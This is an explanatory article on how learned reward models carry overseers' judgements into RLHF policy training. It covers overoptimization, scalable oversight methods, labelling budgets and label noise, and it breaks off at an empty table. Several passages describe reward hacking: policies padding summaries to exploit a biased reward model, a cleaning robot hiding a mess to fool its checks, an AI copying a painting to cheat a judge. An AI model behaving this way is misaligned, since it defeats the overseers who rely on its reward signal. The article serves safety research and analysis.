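# Learned reward models as the bottleneck between better oversight labels and policy training

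## How an overseer's judgement reaches a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on judgements of what it writes. Developers use it for tasks where no program can check the answer. For example, nobody can write a test that separates good summaries from bad ones, but most people can read two summaries and pick the better one. The overseer is whoever makes that judgement, which can be a person, a person helped by an AI system, or an AI judge. Each recorded choice is a label, and the model being trained is the policy.

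Labels seldom train the policy directly, because policy training needs far more scores than an overseer can give. The usual solution follows the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players that can need thousands of hours of practice. The experimenters asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and fitted a separate network to the answers. That network then supplied the reward for training the policy. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work, gave results close to those from training on the true reward.

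The second network is a reward model, which uses little compute to predict how the overseer would judge outputs the overseer has never seen. Whatever the overseer knows about quality reaches the policy through this predictor, along with the predictor's own mistakes. Researchers have worked hard to make overseers' judgements more accurate, and the value of that work depends on how much of the added accuracy the reward model passes on to the policy.

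### From a choice to a reward model

Suppose an overseer reads a 40-page report on a flood defence scheme and two summaries of it written by the policy. Summary A gives the cost and the main engineering risk. Summary B reads more smoothly but leaves out the risk. The overseer picks A. The label contains the report, the two summaries and the overseer's choice, but usually not the reason for the choice or how strongly the overseer preferred A.

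For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gathered 64,832 such comparisons, mostly between short summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model is a language model that could already summarize, with an added layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. They trained it to give A a higher reward than B.

The link between the numbers and the choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

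P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the reward model currently gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that the overseer prefers A is 69%. Training then minimizes the pairwise loss, averaged over all the labels:

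loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here the loss is 0.37, since the overseer chose A. It would have been 1.17 if the overseer had chosen B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigned to the overseer's choice, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. In this case, a label that contradicts the reward model therefore has more than twice the effect of one that agrees with it. This helps correct the model when the overseer has noticed something it missed, but it also gives more weight to the overseer's mistakes when the model was right.

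Pairwise labels determine only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by making the human-written reference summaries average 0. The formula also implies that overseers almost never err when one output is much better than the other. But people press the wrong button at some steady rate, so the 2017 experiments allowed for a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random.

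### From the reward model to the policy

The overseer can now leave the room. The policy writes summaries of new reports, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The danger is that the policy drifts towards text unlike anything in the labelled pairs, where the reward model's scores are guesses. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving:

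maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a report, y is a summary that the policy π writes, and π_ref is the starting policy. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. For a single summary the penalty is β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. If β is 0.1 and π is 20 times as likely as π_ref to write a summary, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3, which lowers a raw score of 2.0 to 1.7. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

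The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n summaries of the same report, and the one with the highest score is kept. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the common formula for the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 summaries and about 5.9 for 1,000, so even a lot of sampling stays fairly near the starting policy. The formula is not exact, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the gap between it and the true divergence is unbounded.

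Unlike best-of-n, policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a batch of summaries, and the algorithm makes those that scored better than expected more probable and the rest less probable, then repeats the process with the updated policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits how much a single update can change the policy. But each update starts where the last one ended, so the changes can add up. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did.

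Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The penalized objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for y is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turning this round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

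r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same report, so the last term cancels. What remains can go straight into the pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

Minimizing this makes A more likely relative to B. The policy's own log-ratio still serves as a kind of reward model and has to fit the same labels, so the problem of imperfect prediction probably remains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites evidence that true quality rises and then falls under direct methods too.

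### Improving the labels

Suppose the flood report is now 900 pages long and the engineering risk is in a hydrology appendix. The overseer no longer notices that B has left it out, and picks B because it reads better. Scalable oversight is the research field that works on this problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as giving AI systems accurate feedback in training even though human judges have limited skill and time. One proposal is debate, introduced in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A more modest proposal is to have a model write a critique of the output for the overseer to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review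 of earlier work that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invent problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help a person judge harder ones. For example, assistants could summarize a novel's plot and check its grammar to help a person judge the novel.

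In most training set-ups, all this still produces a label. Irving and colleagues expected this in the original debate proposal, because people would not have time to judge every debate and a learned predictor would judge most of them. They made the important assumption that this predictor could be less capable than the debaters and could train on less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

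### Where the judgement can get lost

Between the true quality of a summary and the score that trains the policy there are three gaps.

An overseer's label can differ from true quality. Stiennon and colleagues defined quality by their own judgement and trained their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with them on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so much of the disagreement was probably taste or noise. A bias that labellers share does more damage than noise. In an earlier project, which Stiennon and colleagues cite as a warning, the labellers valued something other than what the researchers had in mind, and the policy learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor.

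Another gap lies between the overseer's label and the reward model's prediction on outputs like those the overseer has judged. This gap can look negligible on average even when the reward model is biased. On pairs of news summaries, a kind of text absent from its training, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time. But the reward model had learned to favour length more than the labellers did. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

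The remaining gap is between the reward model's accuracy on the collected data and its accuracy on what the optimized policy produces. The two differ because optimization selects for high scores, and a summary can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A policy that pads its summaries will score well on the reward model just described. After heavy optimization against an earlier version of that model, the earlier version's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

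The gaps do not simply add up, because a reward model can correct some labelling errors. If labellers err at random, their mistakes average out over many labels, and the reward model's prediction can be closer to the truth than any single label was. But the reward model learns any error that all the labellers share. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a strong model can outperform a weak labeller by training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. The effect was especially weak in reward modelling, the step that matters here.

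Debate, critiques and recursive reward modelling act directly only on the gap between true quality and the label. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguished overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the reward model and the labels from overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They listed recursive reward modelling as a remedy for the latter. In their experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaced the human overseer. Its score is the gold reward, and the score of the smaller model trained on its labels is the proxy reward. The labels were therefore correct by definition, but overoptimization still occurred. The design is cheap and exact, but it cannot measure the benefit of better oversight unless researchers deliberately make the labels worse.

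It is an open question whether better labels also narrow the other two gaps. They might, because consistent labels are easier to fit and a reward model that has learned fewer of its overseer's biases leaves the policy less to exploit, but there are also decent arguments that they don't.

The reward model usually doesn't receive the help the overseer had in choosing a label. For example, an overseer comparing two summaries of a report might switch from B to A after a critic points to page 612. The reward model receives the report, the two summaries and the overseer's final choice. Unless it can find page 612 unaided, it will fit whatever else tends to go with winning, perhaps length or a cautious tone, and the more accurate label may not improve its predictions. A developer could also give the reward model the critique or the debate, as Irving and colleagues envisaged for their predictor.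 Someone would then have to generate a critique or a debate for every output in policy training, so scoring each output would take more work.

Even a perfect reward model would leave some risk. Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap", in which training fails to produce the behaviour the reward favours, for instance because the policy never tried it. Buhl and colleagues treat the accuracy of feedback separately from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system can do well on an accurate reward in training but pursue something else in new situations.

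### Measuring how much gets through

To say how much of an improvement reaches the policy, researchers often use performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (result of the method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose a policy trained on unaided labels writes a good summary 60% of the time, and one trained on the true quality of every output does so 80% of the time. If a policy trained on debate-assisted labels reaches 65%, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25. If it fell to 58% instead, its PGR would be −0.1. If debate had closed three quarters of the gap in label accuracy, a PGR of 0.25 would suggest, but not prove, a large loss between the labels and the policy, because policy quality need not rise in proportion to label accuracy.

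In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert overseer. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the expert's rating by 39 points. When the small model graded the stories itself, training recovered 8% of that gain, or about 3 points, before overoptimization set in. In their other task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments, the same approach recovered 39% of an 18-point gap, or about 7 points.

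PGR figures from different papers need to be compared with care because the papers define zero and one differently. For Burns and colleagues, zero is the performance of the weak supervisor. For Ye and Benton, it is the performance of the policy before training, which is a lower baseline if training on weak labels helps at all. Ye and Benton set one at the best rating the expert gave after training on the expert's own scores, so a PGR of 1 means that the expert rated the cheaper method's results just as highly. If the expert overrates ornate prose, both policies will have learned to produce it, and PGR will still be 1.

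## Working out how many judgements the overseer can afford to give

A developer who could afford to have the overseer judge every output would not need a reward model. Whether they can afford this depends on how much a judgement costs relative to an output. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, gave the rule of thumb that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, developers should consult the overseer on fewer than a tenth of the policy's outputs during training.

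Suppose the policy spends 1 unit writing an output, the overseer spends k units judging one, and the overseer judges a fraction f of them. The average cost per output is then

1 + f · k

With k = 10, judging everything multiplies the cost by 11, while judging a tenth doubles it. If the overseer judges less than a tenth, it costs less than the policy. Christiano didn't want developers who pay for careful oversight to fall far behind those who don't. But he thought even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

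Human experts cost far more than ten times as much as a language model. If a model writes a summary for one cent and an expert charges 50 dollars to check it, k is 5,000, and the rule allows one check for every 5,000 summaries.

### A worked budget

The figures here are illustrative. A civil engineer takes 30 minutes to check one summary of a flood report, at a cost of 50 dollars, and a training run needs scores for 100,000 summaries. Checking all of them would cost 5 million dollars and take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If engineers check only 3,000 summaries and the developer trains a reward model on their labels, the checks cost 150,000 dollars, plus some computing, and ten engineers could finish them in about four weeks. Writing all 100,000 summaries at a cent each costs 1,000 dollars, so the developer still pays 150 times as much for judgement as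 for writing. Christiano's rule would have allowed only 20 checks.

The reward model saves 4.85 million dollars on the first run. It saves more if that run goes wrong and the developer has to start again, because the same reward model can score another 100,000 summaries for the price of the computing. The developer could instead spend the five million dollars on better labels for 3,000 summaries, which would pay for nearly 17 hours on each. That is enough time to read the appendices, redo some of the calculations or judge a long debate. Most of the elaborate forms of oversight are affordable only if the overseer can skip most of the outputs.

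If the engineers finish labelling before training starts, all 100,000 scores are predictions by the reward model. It has to generalize from 3,000 judgements to new reports, and to summaries written by a policy that training has changed.

Rare faults are a particular problem because the labelled set may not include them. A fault that appears in one summary in 1,000 will turn up about three times in the set, and has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. For a fault that appears in one summary in 10,000, the chance of missing it is 74%. If the set misses a fault, the reward model may score summaries with that fault highly, and training will then make the fault more common.

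### Learning when most rewards are missing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this problem "scalable oversight". The paper sorts machine learning accidents by cause. A designer can write down the wrong objective, or have the right objective but a learning process that goes wrong. Scalable oversight covers the case in which the designer can evaluate the right objective, but doing so takes too much effort to repeat often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

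They stated the problem more formally as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task over many episodes and sees its reward in only a small fraction of them, but its performance is measured by the reward from all of them. The goal is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible. In the random version, the rewards it sees are chosen at random. In the active version, the agent requests the rewards it would learn most from, and tries to keep both the number of requests and the training time low. A simple baseline discards the episodes without visible rewards and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest. In the worked budget, this would mean learning from 3,000 summaries and ignoring the others.

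One approach is to train a reward model to predict the reward in episodes without rewards, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used a reward model to train agents with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. An agent can also use episodes without rewards to learn how its environment behaves.

An agent in this setting also has to learn when easily obtained signals stop predicting the true reward. The cleaning robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and that visible dirt predicts the user's answer. If the robot hid a mess under the rug, the user would see no dirt and call the room clean, but that answer would no longer predict the result of a full inspection. Amodei and colleagues hoped that an agent with a rare but reliable true reward would avoid such tricks,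 because it would have an incentive to keep those signals informative. Ordinary RLHF removes this incentive because it trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward itself, so the policy isn't penalized for fooling the predictor.

A more basic doubt about the approach is that a few evaluations may contain too little information to identify the reward the designer intended, however well the agent uses them.

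### Quality against cost per action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that discussions of oversight often neglect the budget. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any of which a person could eventually understand, but too many for anyone to pay for that much study of each. People tend to picture instead an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that no human could understand. In Shlegeris's case, a good oversight technique gives better judgements for the same money, or equally good ones for less. For example, a reviewer of a coding agent's change to a large program has to decide how good the change is and whether it adds a security hole. The reviewer could probably do both after studying the codebase, the tests and the record of the agent's work.

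The two pictures match for extremely subtle actions, because checking one would take more than the project's entire budget. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible that the developer would miss a dangerous action by such a model after spending the entire budget on checking it, but much more plausible that a reviewer with half an hour would.

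This seems right for code review, but for some tasks checking takes far more work than doing the task. Christiano gave the example of an AI that has to paint an original picture. It can cheat by copying one existing painting, while a judge who wants to rule out copying has to consider every existing painting. Showing the judge which pictures the AI looked at would make the check quick, unless the AI has memorized the painting in its weights.

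Shlegeris also separates throughput, which is how many labels the overseer can produce within the budget, from latency, which is how long each label takes to arrive. Hiring 20 engineers instead of 10 would halve the four weeks that 3,000 labels take, but each check would still last 30 minutes, a serious delay for an agent that needs approval before a risky action. Late labels also make training less effective if the policy changes while the developer is still collecting them. A reward model can score outputs almost at once, but it can't learn anything new from the engineers until they finish their checks.

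### How much data alignment will need

Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the overoptimization study with Gao and colleagues, has asked how much alignment data developers will need in the long run. The answer affects what they should work on now. If they need a lot, they will have to delegate the labelling to many people, so they should work on choosing labellers, keeping out saboteurs, writing instructions, designing interfaces and checking quality. If they need only a little, they can scrutinize every label, and perhaps consult the public about which examples to include.

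In the worked budget, 150,000 dollars would buy 3,000 checks of half an hour, 300 of five hours or 30 of 50 hours. One wrong label is 0.03% of the largest set and 3.3% of the smallest, so a developer who relies on 30 labels needs to get nearly all of them right.

Pretraining is the main reason to expect that little data will be needed. Larger pretrained models learn a given task from fewer examples, and a model that already understands what people want may need only a short instruction to act on it. Models could also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good, leaving people to supply a small amount of data at the end. Data quality might matter only in the last few rounds of training. Leike and colleagues similarly hoped that agents with concepts close to human intentions would need much less feedback.

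*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) gives some support for the first of these claims. Like the 2016 paper, it treats scalable oversight as a cost problem. In one experiment, Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models of different sizes on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Sets of 256 and 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the larger Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten labels.

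Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have helped GPT-4o-mini in ways they could not see. The models had also learned many of the answers before fine-tuning, and no policy was being trained in a way that could exploit the classifier's mistakes. A reward model has to stay accurate while a policy is trained against it, which may take many more labels.

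There are several reasons to expect a greater need for data. A reward carries very little information, and models that learn simple video games from scratch can need tens or hundreds of millions of samples. Pretraining helps, but a model of any size still needs some information about what its developers want. Some ways of reducing the need for data are also risky, because a model that has learned all about its own evaluation can more easily exploit it. And as models take on harder and more specialized work, they will need more information about how to do it.

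Hilton suspected that developers would ultimately need little data, but thought they could probably afford a lot. RLHF projects at the time used thousands of hours of human feedback. Hilton thought developers would accept adding 1% or more to the cost of training for alignment, which would pay for more than a hundred times as much feedback. Shlegeris instead concludes from sample efficiency that the best plan for early transformative models may be to buy far fewer labels than developers do today and spend much more on each.

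### Repeating the compression

In the worked budget, the engineers' judgements are used once to train a predictor that takes little compute to run. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling do something similar at every stage, and use each trained model to help produce the training signal for the next.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification. An expert, H, splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, X, and combines the answers. X then trains to give the combined answer directly. This makes X a better assistant, so H can use it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. H doesn't have time to do this for every training example, so another model, H′, learns to imitate H and does most of H's work. Information can get lost when H′ learns to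 imitate H, and again when X learns to give the combined answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the human expert H. In one problem, X is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 16 shuffles, H queries X for its position after eight, then for where another eight would move it from there. Depending on the problem, training needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more queries than these toy problems did.

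X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. At each level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. In principle, these errors can compound badly. If mistakes are independent and each round of imitation makes X get wrong 1% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, X would be right 99% of the time for two shuffles, 97% for four and 73% for 32.

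That did not happen in the experiments, where X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than when trained on correct answers. X probably picked up the pattern behind answers that were mostly right, so scattered mistakes averaged out. H also returned a question mark when it received inconsistent answers, which would have stopped some errors from spreading.

A systematic error would be harder to remove. These experiments also had the advantage that X only copied answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, X would instead be trained to maximize a reward function learned from the team. X would then be rewarded for finding the predictor's errors, and could pass on more of them than it received.

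Recursive reward modelling already works this way. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, a person's unaided judgements train a reward model for an agent, A₁. A₁ then helps the person judge the outputs of A₂, those judgements train A₂'s reward model, and so on. Suppose A₁ checks hydrology appendices and A₂ writes the summaries. If A₁'s reward model overrated confident answers, A₁ may confidently report that an appendix contains no serious risk. The engineer believes the report and prefers the summary that leaves the risk out. A₂'s reward model learns this preference, and nothing in the labels shows that the mistake began with A₁.

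Gaps in the checking do similar damage. If no assistant looks at maintenance costs, A₂ can write anything about them. The person also does a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage, so they are less likely to notice. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes grow or die out along the chain, and suggested using several agents or training some of them to look for errors.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analyses a process in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step, and derives the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. Adding steps can make each jump in ability smaller, but every step is another chance to fail. For example, if failures are independent, ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time will all succeed 82% of the time, while three larger steps at 90% each will all succeed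 73% of the time.

Experiments on models that learn from their predecessors offer a loose analogy. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, then trained a series of new versions, each on the outputs of the one before. Under supervised fine-tuning the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When the training data were free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

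Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, using the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. No overseer judged the answers, so this doesn't test amplification or recursive reward modelling. It does give developers a reason to try restarting from the original weights at each stage, though this repeats some of the training.

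## Choosing between more labels and better labels

A developer with $150,000 to spend on engineers' time can buy 3,000 half-hour checks or 1,500 hour-long ones. The longer checks should contain fewer mistakes. Which set gives the more accurate reward model depends partly on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### The price of random mistakes

Suppose careful overseers would prefer summary A to summary B with probability p, and chance reverses a share e of their labels, perhaps because people get tired or click the wrong button. The recorded labels then favour A with probability

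p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Count each label for A as +1 and each label for B as −1. Without mistakes, the average label is 2p − 1. With them it is

2p′ − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)

The signal in each label has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2e. The labels are still +1 or −1, so they scatter about as much as before, unless nearly everyone would have chosen the same summary. Averaging n labels reduces random error in proportion to 1/√n, so to make up for the weaker signal the developer needs roughly

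1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, that is 1/0.8², or about 1.6 times as many. If 25% are wrong it is 4 times, and at 40% it is 25 times. At 50% the labels contain no information at all.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved a result in *Provably Robust DPO* that implies the same factor. They adjusted DPO to correct for a known share e of flipped labels, and showed that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. To keep that bound fixed as e rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes a simple class of policies, so the factor is only a rough guide for a large reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives the factor some experimental support. With 33.6% of 300,000 labels wrong, the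 scaling trend kept its shape but fitted slightly less well, probably because noisy labels need more comparisons to average out.

According to the formula, if a quarter of the half-hour checks are wrong, the developer needs four of them, for a total of 200 dollars, to learn as much as from one perfect label. An hour-long check costs 100 dollars, so it is better value only if the extra half hour cuts the error rate below about 15%.

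Developers rarely know e, but they can measure how often two overseers disagree. If both err independently at rate e, they disagree on a share d = 2e(1 − e) of pairs, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − 2d). *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites about 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement among human labellers. That would mean each labeller is wrong about 15% of the time and the developer needs twice as many labels. The estimate fails if the overseers tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers.

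### The ranking survives but the margins shrink

As long as e is below one half, p′ is above one half exactly when p is, so with enough labels the majority on every pair still favours the better summary. But the preference becomes weaker. In the earlier example, the reward model scored A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, a difference of 0.8, which predicts that the overseer will choose A 69% of the time. If random errors flip a quarter of the labels, A wins only 59% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.385. A preference of 99% falls to 74.5%, and the difference falls from 4.6 to about 1.1. Large differences therefore shrink more than small ones.

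*Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that when simulated overseers flip labels on easy and hard comparisons alike, no set of scores fits the labels exactly. Suppose summary A scores 0.8 higher than B, and B scores 0.8 higher than C. After the flips, the labels for each of these pairs fit a lead of 0.385, so A should lead C by 0.77. But the flipped labels for A and C fit a lead of 0.69. The reward model's scores can therefore only approximate the three leads, though they will still rank the summaries correctly if every pair is compared equally often.

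Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) saw the margins shrink in practice in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels. As the share rose, the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. Accuracy was less affected, and they concluded that performance did not change until 30–40% of labels were flipped.

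That seems generous. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. A reward model that drops from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy, but guessing would get 50%, so its margin over guessing has shrunk by about a third, from 20 points to 13. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* also cites work in which Bradley-Terry reward models deteriorated once more than 10% of labels were wrong.

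It makes sense that accuracy falls slowly as random label errors increase, because extra labels add little accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their summarization dataset raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1%. Random errors in 25% of labels reduce the information in the dataset fourfold, which at that rate would lower accuracy by only about 2%. The errors also compress the margins between the reward model's scores. Accuracy doesn't measure this compression, but it affects how the reward weighs against the KL penalty when policy training begins.

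### Hard prompts attract more mistakes

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people make errors more often on pairs that are nearly tied. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) found this pattern when people compared image segmentations. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates noise the same way, flipping labels more often when two answers are close in quality.

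Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 45% wrong. The average error rate is 25%, so the formula implies that the dataset needs four times as many labels. But the easy pairs need only 1.2 times as many, and the hard pairs need 100 times. A reward model trained on this dataset will learn the easy distinctions well and the hard ones barely at all, and its average accuracy will be a poor measure of its accuracy on the hard ones.

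How much this matters depends on why the pairs are hard. If two summaries are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. But a pair can also be hard because the overseer can't see a large difference between them, as with the engineering risk in the hydrology appendix. These are the cases where developers want better oversight.

On such pairs the error rate can pass 50%. If 70% of engineers miss the risk and choose the smoother summary, the signal 1 − 2e is −0.4, and extra labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Squaring the signal in the formula removes the minus sign, so the result is a factor of 6.25, and it looks as if a large but feasible number of extra labels would be enough.

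Error rates this high do occur. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with the programmed reward in a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. The labellers may have been judging something reasonable that the reward didn't measure, but collecting more of their labels would not have taught a model the programmed reward.

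### Mistakes that more labels make worse

Systematic error is most extreme when labels are wrong more than half the time on a recognizable kind of pair, but milder forms are easier to miss. Suppose engineers choose the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. With 100 such pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, and the reward model may not learn the preference. With 10,000 pairs, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%, and a well-fitted reward model gives the longer summary a bonus of about 0.4. Extra labels reduce the random part of the error towards zero but leave this bonus in place. The same happens if engineers prefer answers that agree with the reader.

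In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people favour confident answers. They had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived. This is worse than a preference for confident style, because it affects the overseer's judgement of whether an answer is true. Asking labellers to concentrate on facts may not help if confident wording makes the facts look better.

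Some apparent labelling mistakes are disagreements about what to value. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relabelled part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. It found some plain errors. For example, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the answer marked as better suggested more board games. But where the new annotators disagreed with one another, 28% of the cases came from subjective questions, 29% from different criteria and 37% from different thresholds for the same criterion. In other cases both answers were harmful or wrong, but the original labellers had to pick one. Adding a "both are bad" option would take almost no effort and would remove a source of arbitrary labels.

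### How many public labels are wrong

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated error rates for five public datasets: 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP, a set of human preferences drawn from Reddit. They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels which conflict with a model's predictions, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total, but nobody checked all the flagged labels by hand.

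The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, are probably too high. Pan and colleagues treated each response as a separate sample with its own label. This suits the three datasets with low estimates, which contain a score for each response. HH-RLHF and SHP instead record which of two responses won, and a poor response can win against a worse one, so Cleanlab may flag a label that was correct as a comparison. Judging one response alone can also be harder than choosing between two. The classifier in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) was 5 to 15 points less accurate at the single-response task.

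*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) found a far lower error rate in HH-RLHF's test set. It flagged the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 pairs, and an AI arbitrator confirmed 191 of them as errors, or 2.2% of the set. With two more AI models as arbitrators, all three agreed on only 38 errors. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. The audit skipped the other 95% of pairs, so the true rate could be well above 2.2%. A labeling budget would have to cover about 10% more labels to offset random errors at 2.2%, and about 20 times as many at 39%.

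Errors in test labels also distort measured progress. If a share e of test labels is wrong at random, a reward model that is right with probability a appears right with probability e + (1 − 2e)a. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5.

### Spending a fixed budget

Mallen and Belrose compared quantity with quality directly, at a series of fixed labelling budgets. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks with known answers. High-quality labels were the correct answers, at an assumed price of 1 dollar each. Weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, at 10 cents each. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on the weak labels first and then on the high-quality ones. Mallen and Belrose varied the mix and recorded which gave the best accuracy,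 averaged over three datasets:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
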